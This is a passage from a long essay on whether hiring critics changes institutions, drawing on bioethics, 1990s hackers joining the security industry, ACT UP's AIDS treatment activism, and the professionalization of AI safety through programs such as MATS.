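Even an ethicist who is free to object must give executives a reason to listen. BioEdge's *Is a day of doom looming for bioethics?* quotes a warning from John Evans, the sociologist who studied how theologians lost their place in bioethics. Engineers can appeal to physics and lawyers to the law, but Americans tend to think everyone is entitled to their own ethics. Evans advised bioethicists to work out whose ethics they represent before telling powerful people that "ethics" requires them to act against their own interests. He suggested relying on the public's values, as measured by sociologists. Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings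 Center, replied that policy based on surveys would have left women and minorities with few rights.

Ethicists are in a stronger position when they can point to an accepted rule. The board at Advanced Cell Technology, for example, based its consent process on federal standards, even though they did not legally bind the company. Rasmussen similarly argues that no bioethicist should approve a trial that deceives its volunteers, but that an adviser can only explain the arguments about whether to use embryos, because the answer depends on people's deepest values.

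### Which protections work

No controlled study has shown that any protection discussed here keeps ethicists independent. The evidence from individual cases is strongest for job security and the right to publish. Starting in 2010, Elliott publicly criticized his own university over the death of Dan Markingson, a psychiatric patient who killed himself in 2004 while in a drug company's trial there. The university defended its conduct for years. In 2015 Minnesota's legislative auditor found serious ethical problems in the case, and the university suspended enrollment in its psychiatric drug trials. Elliott had tenure, which most hospital consultants and company advisers lack.

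Legal authority also helps, because researchers cannot ignore a review board whose approval they need. But a hospital can still get around the board if it can replace the members, so they also need fixed terms. A stricter remedy is to remove the financial interest. In 2003 the University of Pennsylvania barred researchers from running trials in which they had a large financial stake, though it allowed exceptions.

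A code that requires ethicists to object or resign does not replace the income they may lose by doing so. Certification does not solve this problem either, because a hospital can dismiss a certified consultant and hire a more agreeable one with the same certificate.

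## Does hiring the critics change an industry? Hackers and computer security

Unlike hospital ethicists, who are usually hired before they find anything to criticize, the hackers who embarrassed the software industry in the 1990s were outsiders. They broke into programs for fun, published the flaws they found and ridiculed the companies responsible. Within about ten years, many of them worked for software companies or sold them advice. Hackers disagree about whether this changed the companies more than it changed their critics. Some think they won because the industry adopted their methods, and others think the industry bought them off.

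The fullest history is *Wearing Many Hats* (2022) by Matt Goerzen, who researches the social side of computer security, and Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist who studies hackers. It draws on dozens of interviews and on archives from the 1990s. Many of the hackers who tell this story benefited from the events they describe, so they have reason to remember their mischief as a public service. Goerzen and Coleman interviewed one of them, Chris Wysopal, who later praised their work in a speech at a Microsoft conference, recorded in The BlueHat Podcast's *BlueHat 2024 Day 1 Keynote* (2024).

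### Two routes to respectability

In the 1980s many hackers belonged to small, exclusive crews. In *Anti-security*, Coleman and Goerzen describe members who broke into phone and computer systems illegally, though usually without malice, and bartered the secrets they found. In the mid-1990s, after a wave of arrests, some of them began to publish their discoveries.

Publishing flaws was the hackers' first route to respectability. Until then, a person who found a flaw could report it to CERT, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Wysopal recalled that such reports seemed to disappear. The company responsible for the product might ignore the flaw or fix it silently, and customers might never learn they needed the fix. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an email list where anyone could describe a flaw publicly. Supporters of this practice, known as "full disclosure", argued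 that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that companies acted only under public pressure. Opponents said it helped attackers and amounted to extortion.

Goerzen and Coleman show in *From subversives to CEOs* that Bugtraq also introduced hackers to people who might trust them. Staff at NASA and universities wrote to the same list and could judge the hackers by their work. Some hackers began using their real names to take credit for it.

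The other route was a change of image, in which hackers sorted themselves into "white hats", who worked openly with companies to improve security, and "black hats", who broke into systems for themselves. With these labels, nervous employers could see that some hackers were safe to hire. Wysopal said that his group, L0pht (pronounced "loft"), coined the term "gray hat" because its members did not want people to take them for either corporate consultants or criminals. They released tools that could help attackers as well as defenders.

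Employers had been very nervous. According to Wysopal, the computer maker Silicon Graphics fired Dan Farmer in the 1990s for releasing a program that checked networks for weaknesses. Selling such programs is now a multibillion-dollar business.

### L0pht and Microsoft

L0pht began in 1992 as a place to keep old computers. Two couples in Boston had run out of room at home and rented a loft, where the wives made hats in one half and the husbands set up their machines in the other. *We Got to Be Cool About This* (Fisher, 2018) collects the members' memories of salvaging equipment from dumpsters and of evenings in a bar where anyone who brought a new way to break into a system drank free. Most members had ordinary technology jobs, and they used hacker names partly because they were afraid of being fired.

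The group became more businesslike well before it had any investors. John Lester, a founder who went by Count Zero, wanted a loose collective with no clear purpose. The others wanted to concentrate on security and make the loft pay for itself, so he left. *Microsoft Was Freaking Out* (Fisher, 2018) records both sides' accounts of the parting, which seems to have been fairly friendly.

Microsoft became L0pht's favorite target. In 1997 Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, told a hacker conference how badly Windows protected its users' passwords, and called the method "kindergarten crypto". L0pht sold a program that recovered those passwords, first for $50 and later for $500. *A Disaster Foretold* (Timberg, 2015) reports that one buyer was the federal agency that audits the government's computer systems. That summer Microsoft employees met Zatko and two other critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One of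 the critics called the dinner a good first effort. Zatko said he had nearly walked out. Within weeks L0pht published another attack on the company.

Microsoft then offered to fix any flaws L0pht reported privately, after which L0pht could publish them. Wysopal recalls that L0pht accepted in 2000, while other members recall cooperating earlier. He also says he turned against publishing ready-made attack code after talking to people who had to defend networks. His change of mind looks more like learning than capture, and it seems to have begun before Microsoft was paying him.

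In May 1998 seven members of L0pht testified before a Senate committee under their hacker names. Reporters focused on Zatko's statement that the group could make the internet unusable in 30 minutes. The transcript, the U.S. Senate's *S. Hrg. 105-609*, shows that L0pht also had a political demand. Zatko said companies sold insecure software because it was cheaper and they faced no liability, and he asked the senators to make them liable when their products failed. Another member compared software companies with carmakers, which are held responsible for dangerous defects. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified first, warned that liability could also give people a reason to deny that a problem existed.

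### Inside @stake

L0pht's members wanted to do this work full time but could not earn enough to pay everyone. In January 2000 they joined @stake, a new security consultancy with $10 million from investors. In Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2018), Zatko compares the move to a garage band signing with a record label, which would water down the band's message but bring it to far more people. Other hackers called them sellouts, and Wysopal later told Timberg that "of course we were".

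Clients did not want their consultants to embarrass them in public, and some, including Microsoft, required @stake to keep its findings secret. The investors also disliked the word "hacker". L0pht's popular Hacker News Network became the Security News Network, and @stake soon fired Cris Thomas, who had run it under the name Space Rogue. Poulsen (2000), in *@Stake jilts Phiber Optik*, reports that @stake courted the hacker Mark Abene and then backed out because of his past, months after advertising its merger with a "renowned hacker think-tank".

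Joe Grand, L0pht's youngest member, thought @stake had eroded everything the group stood for. The dot-com collapse was partly to blame, since it forced the company to cut staff. But the secrecy agreements and the renamed website were choices made to please particular clients.

Those agreements also let the hackers into Microsoft, where they changed how the company built software. In 2001, worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, exploited flaws in Microsoft's products, and major customers threatened to leave. In January 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft took thousands of engineers off new products to work on it. It hired @stake to help rebuild its web server software. Wysopal and his colleagues taught the developers to examine a design as an attacker would, and Microsoft made this kind of testing part of its development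 process.

Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' public attacks much of the credit for changing Microsoft's approach to security. The worms and the angry customers probably mattered at least as much. The hackers' more distinctive contribution was knowing what to do when Microsoft finally wanted help, and having a record that made it possible to hire them.

### Dan Geer's dismissal

Dan Geer, @stake's chief technology officer, had not belonged to L0pht, but he had spent about thirty years in research and was used to speaking freely. On September 24, 2003, he and six other specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft's dominance. It argued that because most computers ran Microsoft's software, one attack could spread through nearly all of them, as a blight spreads through a region with a single crop. It also accused Microsoft of deliberately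 making its products hard to replace and called on governments to act. The next day @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there.

@stake said Geer's last day had been Tuesday, the day before the report came out. But according to Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, Geer had introduced himself to reporters on Wednesday as an @stake employee. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part. Geer said it was impossible to know, and that a sufficiently powerful company doesn't need to pick up the phone.

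@stake had a plausible defense. A mailing-list post, Stormwalker's *More on Dan Geer* (2003), quotes an unnamed @stake official who told Computerworld that the problem was "ethics and respect for clients", not the report's content. The report's publisher was a trade group that had already taken sides against Microsoft in antitrust disputes, and few consultancies would let a senior officer help such a group attack a client. But this defense also supports much of what critics of professionalization fear, because it shows that a firm can hire critics in good faith and still be unable to let them criticize its most important customers.

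Most of the other authors had more freedom, since five of the seven ran their own firms, consulted independently or worked at a university. But Geer had also asked nine academics to sign, and all of them refused. He said they had told him the subject was "too hot", and that tenure protected their right to speak but not their research funding. One of the people he approached, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins, told Fisher that he had declined for other reasons. Rubin can hardly have been afraid of Microsoft, since he was an expert witness in a lawsuit against it.

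In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would vary some of its code from one computer to another, to make it harder for a single attack to work on all of them. Geer told CIO Insight that he felt "total vindication", though he thought the underlying danger remained (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Microsoft had adopted a technical version of his argument, but it had no reason to adopt the part about reducing its own dominance.

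### From full disclosure to an agreed procedure

The industry and the hackers took about ten years to agree on how to handle newly found flaws. In 2000 a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy published a policy stating what companies had to do if they wanted him to keep a flaw quiet. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft complained that published attack code was helping people write worms, and asked researchers to be more "responsible". Many found this galling, because Microsoft had sold the faulty software. Wysopal and a colleague then drafted a compromise, but the body that sets internet standards refused to consider it. A group of software and security companies, including Microsoft and @stake, eventually agreed on their own procedure. Work on an international standard began in 2008, with Katie Moussouris, a former @stake employee, representing Microsoft.

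Under this system, now called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company first and gives it time to release a fix. Hackers gave up publishing immediately, and companies could no longer leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. Goerzen and Coleman note in *Hacking Security* that finders may still publish if a company doesn't take its responsibilities seriously, so the system still depends on someone being willing to embarrass the company. Microsoft also switched from releasing fixes at unpredictable times to releasing them monthly.

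Hackers' distrust of government also weakened. Before the Senate hearing, Wysopal had wondered whether officials might haul the group away. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several hackers began advising the government and the military, and Zatko later directed cybersecurity research for the Pentagon. Paid work was not the only reason for the change, since Zatko recalls in Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2018) that he gave free lectures to the CIA and the National Security Agency during the L0pht years.

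### Paid by the bug

Companies can also pay hackers without employing them, by offering bug bounties, which are rewards for privately reporting flaws. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, offered one in 1995, but few other companies did so until the 2000s. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now connect companies with hackers around the world.

In *Bounty Everything* (2022), Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers who do this work and compared them to gig workers. Companies accepted reports from a wide range of people but did not give them the job security or access of permanent staff. Bounty hunters are paid by the flaw, so someone who searches for a week and finds nothing earns nothing, and the second person to report a flaw usually gets no reward either. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* describes one prize of $2 million but says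 that most are closer to $200 than $2,000. Many of the hunters are young people in countries where living costs are low.

Hunters have little bargaining power because the company decides whether a flaw counts and how much it is worth. The company may also decide whether hunters can publish their discoveries, and publications help them find better work. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed hunters about what attracts and frustrates them. They cite earlier findings that hunters are often unsure what they will earn and disappointed by companies' responses. They also found that the two largest platforms hosted only about 3,300 programs worldwide, although the United States alone had more than 10,000 software publishers. Hunters therefore have fewer places to use their skills than the size of the industry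 suggests.

Even so, bounties give a teenager with no degree or connections a legal way to earn money from skills that might once have led to prison. Moussouris, who had known L0pht's members since she was 15 and later worked for HackerOne, told Decipher that she understood why people grieved the loss of hacking's purity. She saw it as a trade-off and thought commercial work had given many people remarkable opportunities.

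### The anti-security movement

In the early 2000s, some hackers in a loose movement called "anti-security" rejected this. They argued that publishing flaws did not necessarily make anyone safer, and that only skilled underground hackers should know about them. They had a point about the danger, because criminals also read L0pht's warnings and could exploit the flaws before companies fixed them. Timberg reports that nobody can know how many break-ins resulted.

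The movement's proposed solution was much worse than its analysis of the problem. It would have left ordinary users ignorant of the flaws in their own computers and dependent on the restraint of a self-appointed elite. Some members also broke into the computers of white-hat professionals to punish them for joining the industry.

Around 2010 a new generation improved the criticism by asking whose security the industry was protecting. Some security companies were selling governments tools to spy on dissidents. Building these tools often takes the same skills as making software safer, so finding more flaws does not help if the wrong customer buys them. Citizen Lab, a research group founded at the University of Toronto in 2001, used hackers' methods to investigate such abuses. A participant in the 1990s scene points out in *Wearing Many Hats*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that activists known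 as cypherpunks were already worrying about government surveillance in that decade, and that many hackers were among them.

Hackers who joined the industry can reply that they made ordinary people safer. Customers now get regular fixes for flaws that companies used to deny or ignore, and Microsoft's later products were harder to attack. The overall gain is hard to measure, because criminals moved on to weaker targets and people now keep far more of their lives online. Thomas told Timberg in 2015 that there was more money and awareness than in 1998 but the same security problems remained.

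### What the industry left out

Companies changed how they work more than L0pht could reasonably have expected in 1997. They invite strangers to find flaws by attacking their products, thank them by name and sometimes pay them. But they resisted the demand L0pht took to the Senate, that software companies be made liable for insecure products. Critics were still asking for such laws in 2015, and Timberg thought tough new rules hard to imagine.

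Much of the founders' culture survived this. Hackers still gather at conferences to show one another what they have broken, and many now do for a living what they used to do in their spare time. In that respect, they came close to what Ngo hoped for in AI safety, where enthusiasts are ready to staff the institutions when the public wants them. But hackers also became less willing to pick public fights. Goerzen and Coleman, who admire what these hackers achieved, conclude that many of them "lost their oppositional edge" in the 2000s.

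Some of that loss was reasonable, since hackers had less reason to complain publicly once companies answered their emails. But Geer was dismissed more than a year after Gates had made security Microsoft's highest priority. By then, hackers could report almost any flaw in Microsoft's software and expect the company to listen, but saying publicly that the company itself was the problem was still safest for people who did not need its business.

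## Can a movement work inside and outside at once? AIDS treatment activism

Hackers who took work from software companies became less willing to criticize them publicly. A movement might avoid this by having some members negotiate while others protest. The negotiators would know what to ask for, and the protests would make their requests harder to refuse. But the protesters may wreck the negotiators' relationships, and the negotiators may settle for things the protesters never wanted. American AIDS activists did both at once in the late 1980s. They won much of what they asked for, but within five years the arrangement had helped to split their best-known group.

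ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, started in New York in March 1987. AIDS was then almost always fatal, and the only approved drug against HIV, the virus that causes it, was AZT, which was new and disappointing. Many members had HIV or were watching friends die. They thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell, was far too slow. In 1988, more than a thousand people demonstrated at its headquarters.

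### How patients became experts

A crowd of protesters can demand faster research but can't easily explain what is wrong with a particular study. Some members, many of them in the New York group's Treatment and Data Committee, therefore taught themselves the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing scripts for a film company, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and at first understood none of it. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing.

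*The Construction of Lay Expertise*, by the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995), describes four ways these "lay experts" gained credibility with scientists. The most important was learning the scientists' language. Scientists are supposed to judge an argument on its merits, so they found it hard to ignore someone who could discuss how the virus copied itself. Lein, who came to meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, found that researchers would answer her once she showed she knew the subject. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to government-funded researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

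Activists also said they spoke for the patients whom researchers needed for their trials. They could tell researchers which rules patients would refuse or secretly break. This gave them bargaining power, but nobody had elected them. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later said she had represented activists, who were only some of the people with AIDS.

Activists also combined moral arguments with arguments about method. Early trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men. Activists said this was unfair, because a trial was often the only way to get a new drug, and bad science, because the results might not apply to everyone who would later take the drug. Researchers who dismissed the moral complaint therefore still had to address the scientific one.

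The remaining tactic was to take sides in disputes that scientists were already having, such as whether trials should admit patients who took other drugs.

### The argument over "clean" trials

Many researchers wanted "clean" data from similar patients taking only the drug under study, because if a patient on two drugs improves, it is hard to know which one helped. But people with AIDS often needed several medicines to treat or prevent infections. Terry Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug he hoped would save his sight, but he was ineligible because he had already taken another drug for the same eye infection. Shortly before he died in 1989, he said his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for the best trial.

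Strict rules could also spoil the data they were meant to protect. Some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took forbidden drugs. Researchers then had the mix of treatments they had tried to avoid, and didn't know who was taking what.

Random assignment allows a trial to include patients who take other medicines. Suppose 1,000 patients join a trial, and 400 of them take a medicine to prevent pneumonia. If chance decides who gets the new drug and who gets a placebo, each group of 500 will include about 200 people on the pneumonia medicine, so that medicine can't explain why one group does much better. The trial may need more people, because other medicines make patients' results more varied and may interact with the new drug. But doctors learn how the drug works in the kind of patient they actually treat.

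This argument already existed in medicine. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which keep conditions uniform, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the variation found in ordinary medical practice. An activist newsletter adopted the distinction in 1988. By siding with the pragmatists, activists gained allies among doctors and statisticians with established credentials. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines.

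### What the activists won

The FDA also let patients have drugs sooner. In *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, FDA commissioner David Kessler (1994) described "parallel track", a program that offered promising drugs still being tested to people who could not join a trial. About 26,000 people received the drug ddI this way, starting in 1989. The FDA approved ddI in October 1991, mainly because it slightly raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, a measure of immune strength. Persuasive evidence that it improved patients' health came six months later.

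In 1992 the agency made this approach a formal policy called accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a deadly disease if the drug improved a laboratory measure reasonably likely to predict better health, but had to confirm the benefit in later studies. Activists had pushed hardest for faster approval, though they had help from a Republican administration that wanted less regulation of business.

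Activists won seats on research committees by combining negotiation with protest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a large network of AIDS trials, whose committees met in private. In late 1989, members of Treatment and Data walked into one of the network's meetings uninvited. Officials offered them an advisory group, but the activists held out for committee seats. In May 1990, a thousand people protested at the NIH campus, and police arrested 82 of them. After a year of pressure, Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute in charge of the trials, opened all the meetings and gave 22 community representatives regular committee seats.

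The activists had taken care to keep Fauci's goodwill. According to Harrington, his colleague Peter Staley suggested having dinner with Fauci to warn him about the NIH protest and assure him that they still wanted to talk. Fauci had already been willing to admit activists to the committees, but many of the researchers on them had not. The protest probably made it easier for him to overrule those researchers.

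Trials also became more representative. The share of the network's new volunteers who were white fell from 82 percent in 1988 to 56 percent in 1994. Over the same period, the number of men for every woman fell from about thirteen to about five.

### The split in New York

Unequal access to officials turned members against one another. By 1990 the Treatment and Data Committee met officials routinely. Most of its members were men, many of them white and HIV-positive. Women in ACT UP were working on another problem. The government had based its definition of AIDS largely on the infections that gay men caught, so many women who were dying of HIV did not officially have AIDS and could not get disability benefits. Officials wanted evidence that HIV caused the women's illnesses, but the trials that might have supplied it had mostly excluded women who could become pregnant.

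The women had to stage a sit-in at an official's office to get a single meeting about this. In December 1990 the government held a conference on women and HIV that the women had demanded. As it ended, three of them ran into men from Treatment and Data in the hotel lobby. The men were on their way to a social event with the same officials.

Some of the women then proposed that ACT UP stop meeting government officials face to face for six months. The men were bewildered, because ACT UP had fought for years to get those meetings and its members were dying. In January 1992 the core of the committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a smaller and more exclusive organization.

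Deborah Gould, a sociologist who belonged to ACT UP for years, argues in *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History* (2012) that access had changed what some members wanted. Once better drugs seemed within reach, they wanted to work on little else. When others raised the exclusion of women from trials, these members asked, "What does this have to do with AIDS?" Many of them already had housing and health care, so medicine was the main thing they lacked.

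David Barr, a white, HIV-positive member of the New York group, gave a similar explanation. He said many of the men had grown up expecting society to look after them and were enraged to find it would let them die. When other members broadened the agenda, these men wondered what the new issues had to do with them. Gould thinks they also feared that ACT UP would abandon them. She rejects the charge that ACT UP was simply a racist organization, because many members, including white gay men, fought for prisoners, drug users and poor patients. Although the women lacked the easy access the men enjoyed, their campaign eventually got the definition of AIDS widened.

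Sarah Schulman, a novelist and ACT UP veteran who wrote a long history of the group, is more critical of TAG. According to Schneps Media, Schulman sees TAG's departure as the climax of the conflict between insiders and outsiders and a sign of ACT UP's coming decline. Maxine Wolfe, a leader of ACT UP's women's work, thought TAG's members were self-serving and had betrayed ACT UP by separating medicine from politics.

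TAG's founders thought they were leaving ACT UP so that they could get on with the work. Barr recalled that ACT UP was trying to run a participatory democracy with nine hundred people in a room, which could work only for a while. The founders kept protesting after they left. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten* records that five days after the split, eight of them chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company over the price of one of its medicines.

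The split may have been as much a symptom of ACT UP's troubles as a cause. San Francisco's chapter had already divided over similar questions in 1990. Leaders were dying, and the early hopes for AZT had faded. *Moving Politics*, Lambda Literary's review of Gould's book on ACT UP, includes these among the possible reasons for the decline.

Outsiders also made mistakes about science. Members of the New York women's caucus attacked a trial testing whether AZT could stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. They considered the trial unethical because it seemed to put fetuses ahead of women. Several Black women who helped run the trial denounced the protesters. AZT turned out to reduce transmission sharply.

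### When activists asked the FDA to slow down

Kessler remembered activists climbing the walls of the FDA building to demand untested drugs. In 1994, activists met with him in a conference room and urged him not to approve HIV drugs too quickly.

A European trial called Concorde had helped change their minds. It followed 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. About half took AZT immediately, and the rest waited until they had symptoms. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but three years later 92 percent of the early group and 93 percent of the others were alive. A drug could evidently improve the count without helping people live longer. *Access Versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996) adds that the drug company Roche won accelerated approval for another drug, ddC, and then never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised.

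Roche now wanted accelerated approval for saquinavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Its evidence was a 24-week study of about 300 patients. In June 1994 TAG and three other groups asked Kessler not to invite the application yet. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) proposed a large trial comparing two doses of saquinavir with a placebo. Patients could also take any of the older HIV drugs. This made it a pragmatic trial, an idea activists were now using to ask for more evidence before approval. A separate program would supply saquinavir to people who had run out of other treatments. According to Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*, the trial would enroll 18,000 people and last two to five years.

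Other activists were furious. *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War*, from POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, describes an unsigned circular that called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". Martin Delaney, founder of the San Francisco group Project Inform, wanted the new drugs approved as fast as possible, even if nobody knew how well they worked. Jeff Getty, another San Francisco activist, had hoped to have one of them in his medicine cabinet by November. At an FDA hearing that September, a Los Angeles doctor complained that his patients were being "protected to death", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Debate Renewed Over Fast Approval for AIDS Drugs* (1994).

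Which side was right depended on how well the drugs worked. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. If protease inhibitors were as weak as AZT, small trials would leave people unsure for years about whether to take them. But small trials would soon reveal a powerful drug, and people would die waiting for the results of a huge one.

TAG settled for less than its first proposal. *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995) lists the conditions TAG set that September. Trials that measured illness and death had to be well under way before approval, but not finished. Harrington says that Roche doubled one of its trials to 3,000 patients and that Abbott, a competitor, tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, with a design from TAG. In Abbott's trial, 1,090 people with AIDS took ritonavir or a placebo along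 with older drugs of their choice. Of those on ritonavir, 4.8 percent died, compared with 8.4 percent of those on the placebo.

The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in late 1995 and fully approved ritonavir a few months later. Patients therefore got good evidence without the long delay that TAG's critics had feared. But ritonavir's benefit was large enough to show up in a trial with far fewer than 18,000 people. This supports the argument, reported by Kessler, that small trials would be enough to show that a really effective drug works.

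### Co-optation or learning?

TAG's critics said it had come to think like the scientists it met. Lein said that her group spent its days answering calls from people desperate for treatment, while East Coast activists did not. Epstein agrees that activists who joined the committees moved closer to the researchers' outlook, and that some came to trust strict trials more than before. But he found little or no evidence that they had been co-opted in any basic sense.

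Learning better explains TAG's shift on drug approval. Its new position threatened Roche's plans and embarrassed the FDA, while the activists who opposed it ended up defending what a drug company wanted. TAG had accepted small donations from the maker of AZT, but its doubts about AZT are unlikely to have pleased the company. The Concorde trial's results would also have worried anyone deciding whether to take AZT, including people with no seat on a committee.

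Learning explains the narrower agenda much less well. No trial had shown that housing or health insurance mattered less than activists used to think. The activists who got committee seats mostly had less need of either, and the committees dealt only with research. The insiders also began to decide which outsiders deserved a hearing. Jason Heyman, a San Francisco activist, recalled a well-known treatment activist telling him to leave a meeting when he raised alternative therapies.

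Expertise can also limit what people ask for. Garance Franke-Ruta, who joined ACT UP at 17 and later worked with TAG, said that the more its members learned, the less they felt able to demand. Some of that was realism about a very difficult virus. But she also thought that people who don't know what is impossible sometimes achieve it.

### Mixed tactics in other movements

Organizations in the civil rights movement used different methods, so researchers can ask whether that variety helped. Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, studied 292 national Black organizations between 1955 and 1988. They measured variety as the chance that two organizations picked at random had different main activities. For ten groups, the score is zero if all of them lobby, and 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.5, if five lobby and five protest.

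When the organizations' tactics were more varied, the Commission on Civil Rights tended to receive a larger federal budget the next year. More varied goals were associated with more protest but did not predict the budget, and variety of tactics did not predict protest. The study had only about thirty yearly observations, and the commission's budget is a narrow measure of success. The organizations also listed 51 kinds of activity, so the study did not directly test combining protest with negotiation. Still, the result fits the finding that environmental protest and insider work did more for legislation together than separately.

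Experiments can test more directly how a radical flank, the more confrontational part of a movement, affects support for its moderates. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and, in some versions, a radical one. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics such as destroying property, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

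Markus Ostarek and colleagues tested the idea on a real protest by surveying 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by less than three percentage points, and other events could have contributed, since the study had no comparison group of people who missed the protest.

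These studies measured public opinion of moderates, not whether officials made concessions to them. They also compared separate groups, whereas in ACT UP the same people often protested outside a building one week and negotiated inside it the next. Officials therefore had less reason to see the negotiators as a reasonable alternative to the protesters.

### When the two roles helped each other

Negotiation and protest worked best together in the campaign for committee seats. The activists had a specific demand that one official could grant, and researchers needed patients' cooperation whether or not they liked the activists. The negotiators had also helped plan the protest, so they could explain its purpose to Fauci.

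The arrangement failed when some members had regular access to officials and others had to stage a sit-in to get one meeting. The women gained so little from relationships with officials that they had less reason to protect them. Sharing the meetings more evenly might have kept both groups in the same organization, though it would not have settled whether drugs or access to health care should come first.

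Separate organizations could fill the inside and outside roles. In January 1993, a year after the split, TAG and ACT UP/New York together threatened to boycott Roche for delaying work on a promising drug. They could cooperate against a shared opponent without agreeing on all their priorities.

Protesters also had to know enough to judge what the negotiators were agreeing to, and ACT UP had trouble teaching them. At Treatment and Data meetings around 1990, a few experts talked in acronyms and complained of overwork while twenty or thirty people sat mostly silent at the back. Harrington's glossary had helped newcomers learn the vocabulary, but by then they needed to learn several sciences, and the people who could teach them were busy or dying.

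## AI safety measured against the earlier cases

AI safety has spent far more money than ACT UP did on teaching newcomers. By late 2026 it has competitive training programs, highly paid jobs and the prospect of legally required audits. Some prominent members also publicly call one of the field's best-known employers reckless. These facts give some support to each of the three views of professionalization, but on several questions nobody has collected the data needed to decide between them.

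### Who gets in

MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced AI safety researchers, grew out of a student side project. Its first class had five fellows, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, an offer rate of 5.7 percent. In comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS gave acceptance rates of 33 percent for summer 2022 and 4.3 percent for summer 2025. Estimates of how fast applications have grown differ. Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold rise in three years, while Kidd's figure of 1.8 times a year compounds to about sixfold over the same length of time.

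The 2026 MATS application asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, which was close to a test of belief. MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference ordering. *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors shortlisted 15.1 percent of the top-scoring fifth of applicants and 3.8 percent of the bottom fifth. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't shortlisted about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

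Psychoanalytic institutes also favored candidates who agreed with them, and a good credential should let people disagree openly with those who award it. But the score probably measures knowledge as well as agreement. Most low scorers dropped out before mentors saw their applications, at stages that largely tested research and technical skill. MATS can also reasonably argue that it looks for people committed to reducing catastrophic risks because donors pay it to reduce them.

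The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted success, which counts against the complaint that the field selects people for attending the right events. But references from AI safety organizations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. MATS (2026) recommends pointing these references out to reviewers, which could make it harder for applicants without contacts in the field to get in.

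MATS also found that a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, although it had ratings only for the people it admitted, most of whom had probably done well on the test. Its analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. The test resembles the medical degree that American psychoanalysts once required, but psychoanalytic institutes seldom checked their own selection as MATS did.

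### What newcomers believe and work on

A commenter told Kidd that by the end of a recent program, half the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed, but accepted that many mentors now care mainly about skill at machine-learning research. Kidd also guessed that fellows spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than fellows did three years earlier, and considered this an improvement. Neither of them had measured what fellows believed. In a poll of the summer 2025 fellows, a significant minority said they had ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book, but that is at best a rough sign of interest in the founders' ideas.

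The field's leaders still hold the founders' main belief. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. People who attend such a meeting are likely to be worried, so the figure is weak evidence of what the thousands of newer specialists believe.

Newcomers could share that belief and still work on different problems. One writer in the community fears "prosaic capture", in which companies hire more and more safety researchers to improve current products and fewer people study the theoretical problems that more powerful systems might pose. Bioethics changed in a similar way when hospital committees needed answers about particular patients, but the similarity is limited. A decision about one patient's respirator could not settle what medicine is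 for. Experiments on today's models may help answer the founders' questions, because these models are much closer to the machines they feared than anything the founders could study in 2005.

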